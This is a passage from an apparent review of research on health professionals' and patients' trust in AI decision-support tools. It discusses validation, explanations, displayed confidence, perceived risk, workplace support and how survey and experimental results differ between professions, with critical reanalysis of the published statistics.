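Actual trustworthiness in this model also depends on the user's standards. A novice might reasonably trust a program that is 85 percent accurate because it does better than the novice would alone, while an expert might require 95 percent. Oddly, this means a system becomes more trustworthy when its users expect less of it. Lowering expectations doesn't help patients, so a hospital would do better to set its standard before looking at a product.

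The health professionals interviewed for *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* (2026) named validation more often than any other reason to trust the program. Ten of the 11 made validity a condition for trusting its results. Five thought it important that colleagues trusted and used it, and three mentioned good experiences of their own.

A colleague's opinion is a useful cue only if the colleague has good evidence. Eight of the 20 patients in the same study would trust the program as long as their doctor did, and three said the program could help them trust their doctor's diagnosis. If the doctor trusts the program because colleagues do, and the colleagues have only heard that it is popular, everyone may feel reassured although nobody has looked at the evidence. The second level of Schlicker and colleagues' model describes how such judgements spread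 from person to person.

Regulatory approval can mislead people too. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (2026) cites an analysis in which only 22 of 521 AI medical devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration had been validated in a randomised controlled trial. Others had undergone weaker kinds of validation. Approval is therefore some evidence that a device works, but a doctor who assumes that an approved device has been tested in a randomised trial will usually be wrong.

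Personal experience has the advantage that it comes from the doctor's own patients, but it is often based on very few cases. Schlicker and colleagues cite research in which a small number of personal experiences influenced laypeople more than the results of large-scale tests. Suppose that 100 doctors each try a program on ten cases, and that it is right 81 percent of the time. The chance that one doctor sees no mistakes is

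0.81¹⁰ ≈ 0.12

About 12 of the doctors would therefore see no mistakes, while about ten would see at least four. These two groups could form very different opinions of the same program, even if every doctor learned the correct answer each time. A program's accuracy can also change after doctors have formed their opinions, for example when a virus mutates and the program becomes worse at recognising it.

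Different people may also compare a system with different alternatives. In *Trustworthy enough?*, Schlicker, Lechner and colleagues studied how people judge medical agents based on large language models. Participants' judgements varied partly because they had different benchmarks for trustworthiness and weighed risks and benefits differently.

A cue that increases trust is not necessarily a good one. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* proposes testing a cue by varying the quality it is supposed to reflect and seeing whether people's trust changes with it. An explanation would fail this test if it made people trust an accurate program and an inaccurate one equally.

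### Explanations and displayed confidence

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested several cues on 28 US professionals involved in breast cancer care, about 60 percent of them radiologists. Each participant classified ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant, first ten images alone and then ten with each of four versions of an AI that was 81 percent accurate. The first version gave only a diagnosis, the second added probabilities, the third also marked the suspected tumour, and the fourth distinguished between more and less certain parts of the marked area.

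Participants rated their trust in each suggestion and their agreement with it on 5-point scales. The table compares suggestions with and without a confidence figure.

| Outcome | AI less than 90 percent confident | AI at least 90 percent confident |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | −0.163 (p = 0.023) | +0.103 (p = 0.169) |
| Agreement | −0.186 (p = 0.005) | +0.108 (p = 0.121) |
| Share of correct diagnoses | −0.087 (p = 0.675) | −0.015 (p = 0.020) |

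Trust was slightly lower when the AI showed low confidence. High confidence made no significant difference, although the abstract says it "substantially increased trust".

The abstract also says that high confidence led to overreliance and made diagnoses less accurate. This claim depends on the last row of the table, where the two p-values seem to be swapped. As printed, they imply a standard error about 30 times as large for low confidence as for high confidence, which is implausible for the same participants doing the same task. Swapping them gives standard errors of 0.037 and 0.036, which are about as close to each other as the two for trust (0.072 and 0.075).

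If the p-values are the wrong way round, high confidence had no significant effect on accuracy, so the result is not evidence of overreliance. Accuracy was instead 8.7 percentage points lower when the AI showed low confidence. That would not be surprising, because images on which the AI has low confidence are probably harder for people too.

The same difference between images also makes the result for trust hard to interpret. Rezaeian and colleagues showed participants the AI's own probabilities rather than randomly assigned confidence values. Participants may have trusted the low-confidence suggestions less because the images were ambiguous or the suggestions looked wrong, and might have trusted them less even without seeing a confidence value. A better test would show everyone the same image and suggestion and randomly vary the displayed confidence.

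Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak's *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024) examined explanations using the same series of AI versions, also with 28 clinicians. More explanation did not always improve trust or diagnostic accuracy. Because everyone saw the versions in the same order, however, growing tiredness could have hidden a benefit from better explanations. In the 2025 paper, stress was 0.39 points higher with the version that first marked the tumour than with the version that gave only a diagnosis (p = 0.015), and the fixed order makes it hard to say why.

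An experiment with random assignment found a much clearer benefit from explanation, but most participants were students. In *Perceived Trust and Professional Identity Threat in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Ackerhans, Wehkamp and colleagues (2025) showed each participant one of eight versions of a fictitious program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The 292 participants, all in Germany, included 278 medical students, eight physicians and six nurses. They took part between late 2022 and summer 2023.

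| Feature of the program | Difference in trust on a 5-point scale | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| It showed the patient data behind the risk score | 0.508 | 0.258 to 0.758 |
| It recommended specific preventive steps and linked to guidelines | 0.262 | 0.067 to 0.456 |
| It required the user's signature | 0.024 | −0.173 to 0.222 |

The difference for explanation is large, about three quarters of a standard deviation. The trust scale included a statement about having confidence in the program and feeling that it works well, so in Mayer and colleagues' terms it partly measured perceived ability. The experiment shows that an explanation can make a program seem better. Because it didn't vary the program's accuracy, it doesn't show whether explanations help people tell a good program from a bad one.

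Ackerhans and colleagues also report that explanations made respondents feel the program threatened their professional identity, for example by reducing their control over clinical decisions. That result (0.351, p = 0.02) comes from a model that holds trust constant. In a simpler analysis of the total effect, explanations made almost no difference to this feeling (0.065, p = 0.43). A hospital that added explanations would see the total effect, so this experiment gives it little reason to worry that explanations would threaten professional identity.

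Explanations can help people distinguish good systems from bad ones, but not reliably. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) found that explanations often increased clinicians' trust in highly effective systems and reduced it in error-prone ones. But they occasionally made clinicians more likely to accept incorrect advice, as supporting citations did in the experiment with physicians and a language model.

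The review also found that more experienced clinicians tended to trust AI less than junior ones did. This could be sensible, because experienced clinicians usually perform better and have less to gain from advice. But individual clinicians often couldn't tell which recommendations were wrong, so an appropriate average level of trust did not guarantee good decisions about particular patients.

### General information, certification and the type of decision

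Professionals often say they want more information about AI tools. In *Implementation of AI in radiology* (2025), 56.3 percent of referring physicians said transparency, including explanations and full disclosure of training data, was important for trust. More than 90 percent of physicians in research cited by *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* wanted comprehensive information about validation.

In an experiment reported in *When Do Physicians Trust AI?* (Kim, Ryan and colleagues, 2026), giving doctors a more detailed description of an AI program had no significant effect on any of their ratings, including their confidence in their decisions and whether they thought the program improved care. Between May 2023 and January 2024, 420 US doctors in family or internal medicine read about treating a patient with help from a fictitious program called MedAssist. Each doctor was randomly assigned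 a more or less detailed description of it.

A sample of this size would probably have detected an effect of about 0.3 standard deviations, so a large effect like the one in the sepsis experiment is unlikely. The results could differ because the two experiments gave people different kinds of information. The sepsis program showed the data behind one patient's score, which a clinician could check against the patient's condition, whereas a longer description of MedAssist as a whole gave the doctors much less to check. The results could also differ because nearly all the participants in the sepsis experiment were students.

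Doctors who had used AI before, or who knew a good deal about it, agreed more strongly that MedAssist improved the care they could provide (by 0.35 points on a 5-point scale), but they did not report more trust in it. Kim and colleagues did not assign this experience at random, so enthusiastic doctors may have been more likely to seek it out.

A hospital could use certification as a cue to trustworthiness without asking every doctor to study the evidence, but the experimental results come from groups other than doctors. In a dissertation, Scharowski reports that certification labels show potential to raise end-users' trust to the level that the AI's trustworthiness warrants. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (2026) randomly varied what 340 people in the United States read about an AI device for patients. The odds that they would use the device were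 1.73 times as high when they read that it had regulatory approval. If half would have used it otherwise, that ratio would raise the share to about 63 percent.

Approval also made participants less likely to have doubts about the device or to want a second opinion. But only high accuracy and an expert's endorsement significantly increased agreement with "I would trust results from this AI device". Patients might reasonably rely on approval because they can't evaluate a validation study themselves. Doctors are better able to do so, so approval may affect them differently.

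A small experiment with clinicians suggests that a system can seem easier to explain without seeming more trustworthy. In *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, Moldt, Festl-Wietek and colleagues (2026) gave each of 68 clinicians in Germany one of three cases, on intensive care, emergency triage or cancer treatment, assigned by day of birth. Ratings of explainability differed between the cases (p = 0.007) and were lowest for triage, where the team had to decide under time pressure. Ratings of trustworthiness did not differ significantly, but with about 23 clinicians per case, the experiment could reliably detect only large differences, so smaller ones may well exist.

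Kim and colleagues found that trust differed by type of decision. Some doctors had to decide whether to prescribe an antidepressant, and others whether to refer a patient for an assessment of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Those deciding on the prescription, which the researchers considered riskier, gave trust ratings 0.21 points lower (p = 0.027) and reported relying more on their own examination (by 0.15 points, p = 0.029).

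The statement about trust was about whether MedAssist would give consistent recommendations for all patients, which is closer to predictability than to a willingness to be vulnerable. The result was also exploratory, one of many outcomes, and the reported p-values aren't corrected for the number of tests. Besides differing in risk, the two decisions concerned different conditions, and one started a treatment while the other only arranged an assessment.

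## How perceived risk and trust are related

In most surveys that measure both, people who trust a system more also see less risk in using it. Researchers disagree about why.

How a hospital should encourage its doctors to use a tool depends on whether trust affects perceived risk or the reverse. If trust lowers perceived risk, winning the doctors' trust would also ease their fears. If those fears keep trust low, the hospital would do better to address the risks first.

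### Five accounts of the link

One view is that trust lowers perceived risk. For example, a hospital may buy an AI that looks for bleeding on brain scans. If a radiologist there trusts the AI's maker to test the program and admit to faults, a missed bleed will seem less likely. The idea is familiar from research on online shopping, where buyers who trust a seller have less reason to fear being cheated. Mou and Cohen (2013), in *Trust and Risk in Consumer Acceptance of e-Services*, associate it with Paul Pavlou, who also worked on the bill-payment study.

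Perceived risk could just as plausibly affect trust. A radiologist who hears that an AI program missed several bleeds at another hospital may start to see it as dangerous and become less willing to depend on it. But lower perceived risk doesn't always increase trust. If a colleague also reads every scan, the AI's mistakes become less dangerous, but no one necessarily trusts the AI more. Mayer and colleagues even expect strict organisational controls to hinder trust, because people may credit the controls for good behaviour.

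Trust and perceived risk could also affect decisions separately. In *Risk and Trust*, Nickel and Vaesen (2012) discuss a client deciding whether to hire a company for a dredging job. The client can estimate the chance that the work will expose wildlife to contaminants, or judge whether the company is competent and cares about its reputation. Either assessment would help the client decide, and the two draw on different evidence.

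If the client investigates the company's methods and monitors every stage of the work, the client has less need to trust the company. This suggests that trust and risk may each change how much the other matters. Trust would matter far more to a client who can neither buy insurance nor check the work than to one who has done both.

In the remaining account, from Mayer and colleagues, neither trust nor perceived risk has to cause the other. People compare their trust in the other party with the risk they see in the situation, and they act if the trust is greater.

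| Account | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Trust lowers perceived risk | Raising trust without changing the danger makes people see less risk |
| Low perceived risk produces trust | Learning that a danger is smaller makes people trust more |
| The two act separately | Each predicts use when the other is constant, and changing one leaves the other alone |
| Each changes the other's effect | Trust predicts use better at some levels of risk than at others |
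| People act when trust exceeds risk | Higher stakes reduce reliance even if trust stays the same |

These accounts can overlap. In particular, a threshold would also make the effect of trust depend on the level of risk.

### The threshold rule and situational risk

Mayer and colleagues use "perceived risk" in an unusually narrow sense. It means a person's view of situational risk, which covers the possible gains and losses of a decision and how likely they seem. It excludes the person's beliefs about the party they might trust.

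Surveys of AI usually include the beliefs that this definition leaves out. For example, when clinicians rate whether the blood calculator could put patients at risk, their answers depend partly on how often they think it is wrong. The table shows how the two meanings differ for three invented doctors.

| Doctor | Decision | How often the doctor thinks the AI is wrong | Situational risk | Perceived risk in a typical AI survey |
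|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | Which cream to use for a mild rash | 1 in 100 | Low | Low |
| Baker | Whether a patient has a brain bleed | 1 in 100 | High | Higher |
| Clark | Whether a patient has a brain bleed | 1 in 10 | High | Highest |

Baker and Clark face the same situational risk, but Clark would score higher on perceived risk in a survey because Clark has a lower opinion of the AI. That opinion is also why Clark trusts the AI less. Part of the negative correlation between trust and perceived risk therefore arises because the questions about each partly measure the same opinion, and that part would appear even if neither influenced the other.

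The threshold rule has a gap of its own, since Mayer and colleagues don't say how to measure trust and risk on the same scale. One way is to ask how accurate the AI would have to be before it makes sense to rely on it. Suppose that checking a recommendation takes time but always reveals an error. Relying on the AI without a check then costs, on average, the chance of an error multiplied by the loss it would cause. This is cheaper than checking only if

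accuracy > 1 − (cost of checking / loss from an error)

The next table applies this to two doctors with different beliefs about the accuracy of the same AI. These beliefs represent their trust in it.

| Loss from an error | Accuracy needed | Doctor who believes the AI is 80 percent accurate | Doctor who believes it is 95 percent accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the cost of checking | 50 percent | Relies | Relies |
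| 10 times | 90 percent | Checks | Relies |
| 100 times | 99 percent | Checks | Checks |

The doctors' opinions of the AI are the same in every row but affect behaviour only in the middle one. Both doctors have reason to check when an error would be disastrous, and neither does when an error hardly matters. If people behave like this, trust should predict reliance poorly when the stakes are either trivial or so high that everybody checks. A survey about one tool and one kind of decision covers only one row.

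Nickel and Vaesen use an example from the theory of knowledge to reach a similar conclusion about stakes. Two neighbours each remember that the bank was open on a recent Saturday. One has an errand that could wait a week, while the other will lose their home unless they deposit a cheque before Monday. Many philosophers feel that only the neighbour with little to lose knows the bank will be open this Saturday, although both have the same evidence. Nickel and Vaesen acknowledge that this intuition is disputed. If it is right, high stakes make trust more important but harder to justify, because the same track record is no longer enough evidence.

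### Mou and Cohen's comparison of rival models

The most direct comparison of the rival accounts uses data on consumers. Mou and Cohen pooled 52 studies of online services published between 2000 and March 2013. Most were about shopping or banking, and a few were about government or health care. The pooled data included 60 correlations between trust and perceived risk, from 21,696 people. Of these correlations, 42 came from student samples, and none of the studies concerned professionals taking advice from AI.

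After correction for measurement error, the average correlations were:

- trust and perceived risk: −0.435
- trust and intention: 0.519
- perceived risk and intention: −0.437

Together these three figures determine how strongly trust and risk each predict intention when the other stays constant:

direct effect of trust = (0.519 − 0.435 × 0.437) / (1 − 0.435²) ≈ 0.41

direct effect of risk = (−0.437 + 0.435 × 0.519) / (1 − 0.435²) ≈ −0.26

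The calculation doesn't assume that trust affects risk or that risk affects trust, so both models contain the same two direct effects, plus a path of −0.435 between trust and risk that points one way or the other. Mou and Cohen tested both models, and both had a CFI of 1.000 because three paths can always reproduce three correlations exactly, just as a straight line can always pass through two points.

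The direction still matters for what a company or a hospital should do, because it changes the total effects.

| Effect on intention | If trust lowers perceived risk | If perceived risk lowers trust |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of trust | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Total effect of trust | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Direct effect of risk | −0.26 | −0.26 |
| Total effect of risk | −0.26 | −0.44 |

The data fit two causal orders perfectly, but these imply different effects on intention. If trust affects perceived risk, raising trust by one standard deviation increases intention twice as much as lowering perceived risk by the same amount. If perceived risk affects trust, the two changes are about equally effective.

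Mou and Cohen also tested a model in which trust and risk each affect intention but are uncorrelated. It fit badly (CFI = 0.65), entirely because it set the correlation between trust and risk to zero when it is actually −0.435. This result rules out the idea that trust and risk are unrelated, but they could still act separately and be correlated for some other reason. For example, people who have had bad experiences online might both trust less and see more risk. A model that allowed the two to correlate would again fit perfectly and give direct effects on intention of 0.41 for trust and −0.26 for risk.

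Two simpler models put everything in a single chain. The chain in which trust affects intention only by lowering perceived risk had a CFI of 0.70, and the chain in which perceived risk affects intention only by lowering trust had a CFI of 0.88. Neither fits the data well enough, so lowering perceived risk is probably not the only way trust is connected with intention. Oddly, the chain that puts risk first fits better.

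### Why fit cannot settle the direction

Mou and Cohen nevertheless conclude that the data best support placing trust before perceived risk. They base this on a larger model that includes consumers' attitude to the service, in which trust lowers perceived risk, both affect attitude, and attitude and trust affect intention. Its CFI was 0.987, the highest of any model whose fit could be tested.

The model leaves out only one possible link, the direct one from perceived risk to intention. Its only implication that the correlations could contradict is therefore that perceived risk does not help predict a person's intention once their trust and attitude are known. Reversing the arrow between trust and risk does not change this implication, so it cannot change the fit.

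The six published correlations fit the model equally well whether the arrow runs from trust to risk or from risk to trust. Chi-square, which measures the model's misfit, comes to 4.74 in both cases when recalculated from those correlations, matching the value Mou and Cohen report. But the estimated total effect of perceived risk on intention more than doubles, from −0.15 if trust comes first to −0.34 if risk does.

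The comparison seemed to favour putting trust before risk because the models also differed in other ways. The preferred model included attitude, while the risk-first models did not. A fair comparison would have changed only the direction of the arrow between trust and risk, and the models would then have fit the data equally well.

The relationship could also run in both directions. A radiologist who trusts a program uses it more, sees that nothing bad happens, begins to think it less risky, and so trusts it more. Mayer and colleagues include a loop of this kind in their model. A questionnaire that people answer only once can't separate the effect of trust on perceived risk from the effect of perceived risk on trust.

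Mou and Cohen also found that, before correction for measurement error, perceived risk had a correlation of −0.43 with trust in the company providing the service but only −0.24 with trust in the website or technology. This finding may be more useful for AI than their preferred model. The difference makes sense if consumers mainly feared that the company would be dishonest. It is hard to know whether the same would hold for AI advice, where the main fear is often that the program will be wrong. Individual studies varied widely, reporting correlations between trust and risk from −0.81 to +0.26.

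### Practitioners in the United Arab Emirates

In *Acceptance and Readiness for AI Among United Arab Emirates–Based Health Care Practitioners* (April 2026), Alsalloum, Badr and colleagues rank trust first for health professionals as well. They recruited 182 people through their own professional networks and surveyed them between April and December 2024. Nurses made up 39 percent of the sample and physicians 18 percent, and 57 percent of respondents worked in Dubai. Three quarters had no experience or training in AI, so many were probably judging a technology they knew mostly by reputation.

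Alsalloum and colleagues used acceptance as the outcome and measured it with a broad scale that combined intention with usefulness, ease of use, social influence, enjoyment and a sense of control. Their trust scale was broad too, covering a general tendency to trust technology as well as beliefs about AI's competence and reliability. Their model also included perceived benefit and "perception", meaning how respondents expected AI to affect their profession and how prepared they felt for it.

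By their estimates, trust is connected with acceptance in four ways.

| Route from trust to acceptance | Calculation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | | 0.452 |
| Through perception | 0.704 × 0.459 | 0.323 |
| Through perceived risk | −0.301 × −0.140 | 0.042 |
| Through perceived benefit | 0.191 × 0.168 | 0.032 |

If trust does come first, its total effect on acceptance is about 0.85, and only 5 percent of that comes from reducing perceived risk. The direct effect is more than ten times as large as the indirect one, though it may be inflated because the trust and acceptance scales overlap heavily.

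Alsalloum and colleagues reasonably hypothesized that trust comes before perceived risk, citing earlier research that treats trust as a foundation for other beliefs, but they did not test this order. As in the consumer data, reversing the path between trust and perceived risk would not change the model's fit. It would change the total effect of perceived risk on acceptance from −0.14 to about −0.38, with nearly two thirds of the effect passing through trust. An administrator who read the published model would probably give reducing perceived risk a low priority, but it looks quite worthwhile under the alternative model, which fits equally well.

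The reported fit is mediocre, with a CFI of 0.906. The paper also gives identical fit figures, to four decimal places, for the measurement model and the model with the arrows. Identical fit is unlikely, because the second model leaves out several links that the first allows. The figures probably describe only the measurement model, in which case the fit of the second model is unknown. The risk scale is also weak, because the underlying construct explains on average only 42 percent of the variation in its items, below the usual minimum of 50 percent.

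The correlation between trust and risk in this survey can help to explain why perceived risk predicts clinicians' intentions so poorly. In the meta-analysis by Dingel and colleagues, intention had a correlation of 0.73 with trust and −0.21 with perceived risk. If trust and risk correlate at about −0.30 among clinicians, as they seem to in the UAE, the direct effect of risk would be

(−0.21 + 0.30 × 0.73) / (1 − 0.30²) ≈ 0.01

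Perceived risk adds almost nothing to the prediction of acceptance once trust is known, which agrees with Pham and colleagues' larger analysis. The calculation is rough because it combines figures from different samples, and Alsalloum and colleagues did find a small direct effect of perceived risk. It also cannot show whether perceived risk matters only because it lowers trust, or is a by-product of distrust and has no influence.

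### Whether trust changes the effect of risk

Surveys test moderation less often than mediation. As a moderator, trust might make risks less of a deterrent without changing how people view them. Someone who thinks AI could leak private data might use it anyway because they trust their employer to deal with the consequences.

*The Influence Battle* (Musau, 2026), a doctoral dissertation, tested the relationship between perceived risk and trust with 297 employees in the United States, from many industries, who used AI at work or intended to. The perceived risk scale covered poor performance, loss of privacy, wasted time and psychological discomfort. The trust scale was about top management's competence, honesty and concern for employees.

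| Predictor of intention to adopt AI | Path coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | −0.378 | below 0.001 |
| Social influence | 0.330 | below 0.001 |
| Trust in top management | 0.021 | 0.642 |
| Social influence × perceived risk | 0.143 | 0.013 |
| Trust in top management × perceived risk | 0.005 | 0.930 |

The last two rows give the moderation tests. Each coefficient shows how much the effect of risk changes when the other belief is one standard deviation higher. The effect of risk on intention was −0.38 for employees with an average social influence score, about −0.24 for those one standard deviation above the average and about −0.52 for those one standard deviation below. Perceived risk seems to deter people less when those around them favour AI.

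Trust in management made no such difference. The 95 percent interval for its moderating effect runs from about −0.10 to 0.11, so an effect as large as that of social influence is unlikely. Employees who trusted management saw less risk in AI (a correlation of −0.30) and intended somewhat more strongly to adopt it (0.22). The link with intention almost disappeared once Musau held perceived risk and social influence constant. This could be because trusting management makes AI seem less risky, but a general tendency to view the workplace favorably could produce the same pattern.

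This is only indirect evidence about AI decision support, because an employee can trust management and still think the software it bought is unreliable. A better test would measure employees' trust in the system itself, for a decision on which they receive its advice.

### Experiments that vary risk

*The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025) reports an experiment that tested whether changing people's beliefs about the risk of automated cars changes their trust in them. Some participants received information that presented the cars as high-risk, others received information that presented them as low-risk, and a control group received neither. Afterwards, trust was lowest in the high-risk group and highest in the low-risk group, and all the differences were statistically significant.

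This experiment gives better evidence than the surveys do that information about risk can change trust, but it doesn't show that perceived risk changed first. Telling people that a car is dangerous also tells them that it drives badly, so the information could have directly lowered their opinion of the car's ability, and that could have made it seem more dangerous. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, the experiment changed beliefs about the trusted party and not the situational risk.

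The researchers suggest that warning people about risks may also soften the impact of errors. When the car made errors, perceived risk rose more sharply in the control group than among people who had received the high-risk information. If the same is true of doctors, those whose hospital is frank about a tool's faults might trust it less at first but be less alarmed when it fails.

Testing the threshold rule requires an experiment that changes the stakes but keeps the automation the same. Satterfield, in *The Influence of Risk on Trust in Automation*, notes that researchers have not studied the effect of risk extensively. One reason is that they cannot ethically expose participants to serious harm, so they have instead used invented stories about danger or threatened participants with a longer session.

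Sato and colleagues (2020) told one group that they would have to repeat the experiment if they performed poorly. These participants perceived considerably more risk than the others, but their overall trust in the automation was no different. They trusted it slightly more only when the workload was heavy. Perkins and colleagues (2010) measured behaviour instead, in a task where automation helped to plan a driving route. Participants relied on the automation less when the scenario described more hazards on the road.

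Together, these two results seem to fit the threshold rule, with higher stakes reducing reliance while trust stays about the same. But they come from different people doing different tasks. Trust may also have fallen unnoticed in the route-planning task, because the experiment did not focus on it.

An experiment by Chancey and colleagues (2017) is more informative because it measured both trust and behaviour. They varied how reliable the automation was and what kind of errors it made, and told some participants that poor performance would extend the session without extra pay. Trust helped explain why participants complied more with some versions of the automation than with others, but only among those who faced this threat.

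The two doctors in the earlier example behave this way. When nothing is at stake, a person who distrusts a program may follow it anyway because checking is a nuisance. Once mistakes have consequences, the same person has a reason to check, and trust begins to predict who checks. The result also supports the more general idea that risk changes the effect of trust. It fits less well with a simple chain from trust to perceived risk to behaviour, in which trust would have the same effect whatever the stakes.

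Higher stakes don't always make people more cautious about automation. Lyons and Stokes (2012) gave participants a military navigation task with help from a human adviser and an automated tool. Participants favoured the tool more when the danger of attack was high. However, the human adviser gave no reasons for the recommended route and, in the high-risk condition, contradicted the record of past attacks. Preferring the tool was therefore sensible, and we can infer little from it about whether danger makes people favour machines in general.

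All these stakes, such as having to stay longer in a laboratory, are mild compared with those of a doctor or an army officer. Missing a brain bleed, for example, can kill a patient. Virtual reality can partly solve this problem by making participants seem to fall from a great height after a mistake, without hurting them. This makes danger to oneself more vivid, but professionals' mistakes mostly endanger other people.

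In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, which came closer to professional practice, doctors trusted the AI slightly less with a prescription than with a referral. This seems to contradict the finding that stakes leave trust unchanged, but the doctors may have thought the AI would be worse at one of the two conditions involved.

In a cleaner test, experimenters would give every doctor the same cases and the same AI, and tell a randomly chosen half that a colleague will review each decision before treatment starts. The review makes an error less likely to harm a patient without changing how good the AI is. The experimenters would then measure trust, perceived risk and how often the doctors check the AI's advice. If the threshold rule is right, doctors whose decisions aren't reviewed should check the advice more often but trust the AI as much as the others do. If trust depends on perceived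 risk, they should also trust it less.

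## How the results differ between professions and workplaces

Professionals who hold the same opinion of an AI tool can still differ in whether they plan to use it, or are even able to, because their workplaces differ. Two of UTAUT's four predictors cover the workplace. Social influence concerns what colleagues and superiors want, and facilitating conditions concern the organisation's support.

### When the workplace outweighs private beliefs

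Colleagues can influence a professional in several ways, and questionnaires rarely separate them. A nurse might use a program that predicts falls because the head of the ward expects it, because an experienced colleague has found it reliable, or because the ward plans its night rounds from the program's list and ignoring the list would disrupt everyone's work. In each case the nurse could truthfully agree with a questionnaire item saying that people who matter want nurses to use the program. The reason still matters to a hospital, because pressure may stop working when the head of the ward leaves, while a good reputation among colleagues probably lasts longer.

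Facilitating conditions, such as whether a tool is installed, can limit how many professionals use it even when most are willing. Suppose 80 of a hospital's 100 doctors are willing to use a diagnostic tool, but only 20 of the 100 have it on their computers. If willing and unwilling doctors are equally likely to have it, 16 will use it. Persuading every unwilling doctor would raise that number to 20, whereas installing the tool on every computer would raise it to 80. Once every doctor has access, the hospital can gain users only by persuading the 20 who are unwilling.

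In practice, more health professionals seem willing to use AI than receive support for it. In the larger Saudi survey, *Attitudes, perceptions, and factors influencing the adoption of artificial intelligence*, 72 percent of health professionals were willing to use AI, but only 37 percent thought their organisation provided adequate resources and support. *Conditional Acceptance and the Optimism–Knowledge Gap* (2026), a review of 35 Italian studies, found that between 68 and 98 percent of health professionals accepted AI, depending on training, clear regulation and professional autonomy. Only 17 to 18 percent had any formal training in AI.

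Clinicians also often mention support when researchers ask what helps or hinders their use of AI. *Barriers to and facilitators of clinician acceptance and use of artificial intelligence* (Scipion, Manchester and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 46 studies published up to August 2023. Performance expectancy and facilitating conditions were the most frequent themes in both richer and poorer countries and at every level of care. Going by the review's references, 44 of the studies discuss performance expectancy, 29 facilitating conditions, 16 effort expectancy and 11 social influence.

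These figures show how many studies discuss a theme, not how strongly it is linked to acceptance. Social influence comes last, but in the meta-analysis by Dingel and colleagues it correlated with intention as strongly as performance expectancy did. It may come up less often because clinicians find it easier to tell a researcher that a tool is slow than that they follow their colleagues' example. Some studies may also not have asked about colleagues.

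Scipion and colleagues found that clinicians' worries differed by level of care. Those in primary care feared that AI would take over their jobs or make care less personal. Those in tertiary care (highly specialised hospitals) feared losing their autonomy and skills, and wondered who would be liable for errors. This difference seems plausible, but it rests on 13 studies that each looked at a single level of care, and only four of those were in tertiary care. If a worry seems absent from one level, the few studies there may just not have covered it.

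*An integrative review on the acceptance of artificial intelligence among healthcare professionals* (2023), an older review of 42 articles about hospitals, found more consistent results for two obstacles to acceptance: fear of losing autonomy and difficulty fitting AI into the workflow. The studies disagreed about whether clinicians thought AI would affect the number of errors, possibly because the systems and professions differed.

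### Physicians and nurses in China

*Attitudes, Perceptions, and Factors Influencing the Adoption of AI in Health Care* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a nationwide survey in China that asked 991 physicians and 1,714 nurses the same questions in December 2024. The national medical and nursing associations helped collect the answers. The respondents were volunteers, and most worked in large tertiary hospitals. The outcome was intention to use medical AI.

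Physicians and nurses were almost equally willing to use AI decision support, averaging 3.97 and 3.98 on a 5-point scale, but different beliefs predicted willingness in each group.

The published coefficients are hard to compare with one another because each scale adds up the answers to between two and five items. To put every scale on a range from 1 to 5, one can multiply a coefficient by the number of items in the predictor and divide by four, the number of items in the intention scale. For effort expectancy among physicians, this gives

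0.681 × 2 / 4 ≈ 0.34

The table shows all the coefficients after this conversion. Each is the difference in intention associated with a one-point difference in one belief, with the other beliefs and the respondent's background held constant.

| Belief | Physicians | Nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Performance expectancy | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Effort expectancy | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Social influence | 0.20 | 0.07 |
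| Facilitating conditions | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Perceived risk | 0.02 (not significant) | −0.05 |

Performance expectancy was linked to intention about twice as strongly among nurses as among physicians, while social influence was linked to it almost three times as strongly among physicians as among nurses. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95 percent intervals for the two professions don't overlap for either belief. The intervals don't overlap for effort expectancy either, but they do for facilitating conditions.

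But the two professions may have been thinking of different tools, because the questions were about "medical AI" in general. When Dai and colleagues asked which applications interested people most, physicians most often chose help with diagnosis (85 percent) and nurses chose patient monitoring (82 percent). A nurse can probably see fairly quickly whether a monitoring system saves work, while physicians may find it harder to judge a diagnostic system on their own and so pay more attention to what colleagues do. If so, nurses who were given a diagnostic system might answer much as the physicians did.

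The link between perceived risk and intention to use AI also differed between physicians and nurses, though it was tiny. Greater perceived risk went with a weaker intention only among nurses, even though physicians were more likely to worry about disputes and legal liability (53 against 46 percent).

The survey also suggests how a hospital's interest in AI might affect its staff. On the original 4-to-20 intention scale, physicians who said their hospital gave AI a lot of attention scored 1.0 point higher than those who said it gave AI little. Among nurses, the difference was 1.07 points. When Dai and colleagues added the five beliefs to the model, the differences shrank to 0.03 for physicians and 0.22 for nurses and were no longer significant.

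The hospital may still make a difference. Two of the added beliefs are social influence, with items such as "My colleagues are actively using medical AI", and facilitating conditions, which covers equipment and training. A hospital that takes AI seriously would affect both, so holding them constant removes much of the hospital's effect. Facilitating conditions also seem to shape what people think of the tools. In Dai and colleagues' mediation analysis, 38 percent of the effect of facilitating conditions on physicians' intention passed through performance and effort expectancy, as did 45 percent of the effect on nurses' intention.

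Only 23 percent of the physicians and 17 percent of the nurses had ever used medical AI. About half of each group thought their hospital could provide the equipment and support they would need, so lack of access may partly explain why more were willing to use it than had done so.

### Emergency surgeons and shared accountability

Surgeons are personally responsible for decisions they often make quickly and with incomplete information. *Artificial intelligence in trauma and emergency surgery* (Dal Mas, Massaro and colleagues, 2026) used a survey to test whether surgeons accept AI more readily if they believe others should share that responsibility. An international society of emergency surgeons publicised the survey, and 650 physicians from 72 countries responded. The analysis covers 624 of them, three quarters of whom worked in Europe. They responded between November 2021 and August 2022,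 before ChatGPT was released, so their views may have changed a good deal since.

Dal Mas and colleagues kept performance expectancy but replaced UTAUT's other predictors with measures meant to suit surgery.

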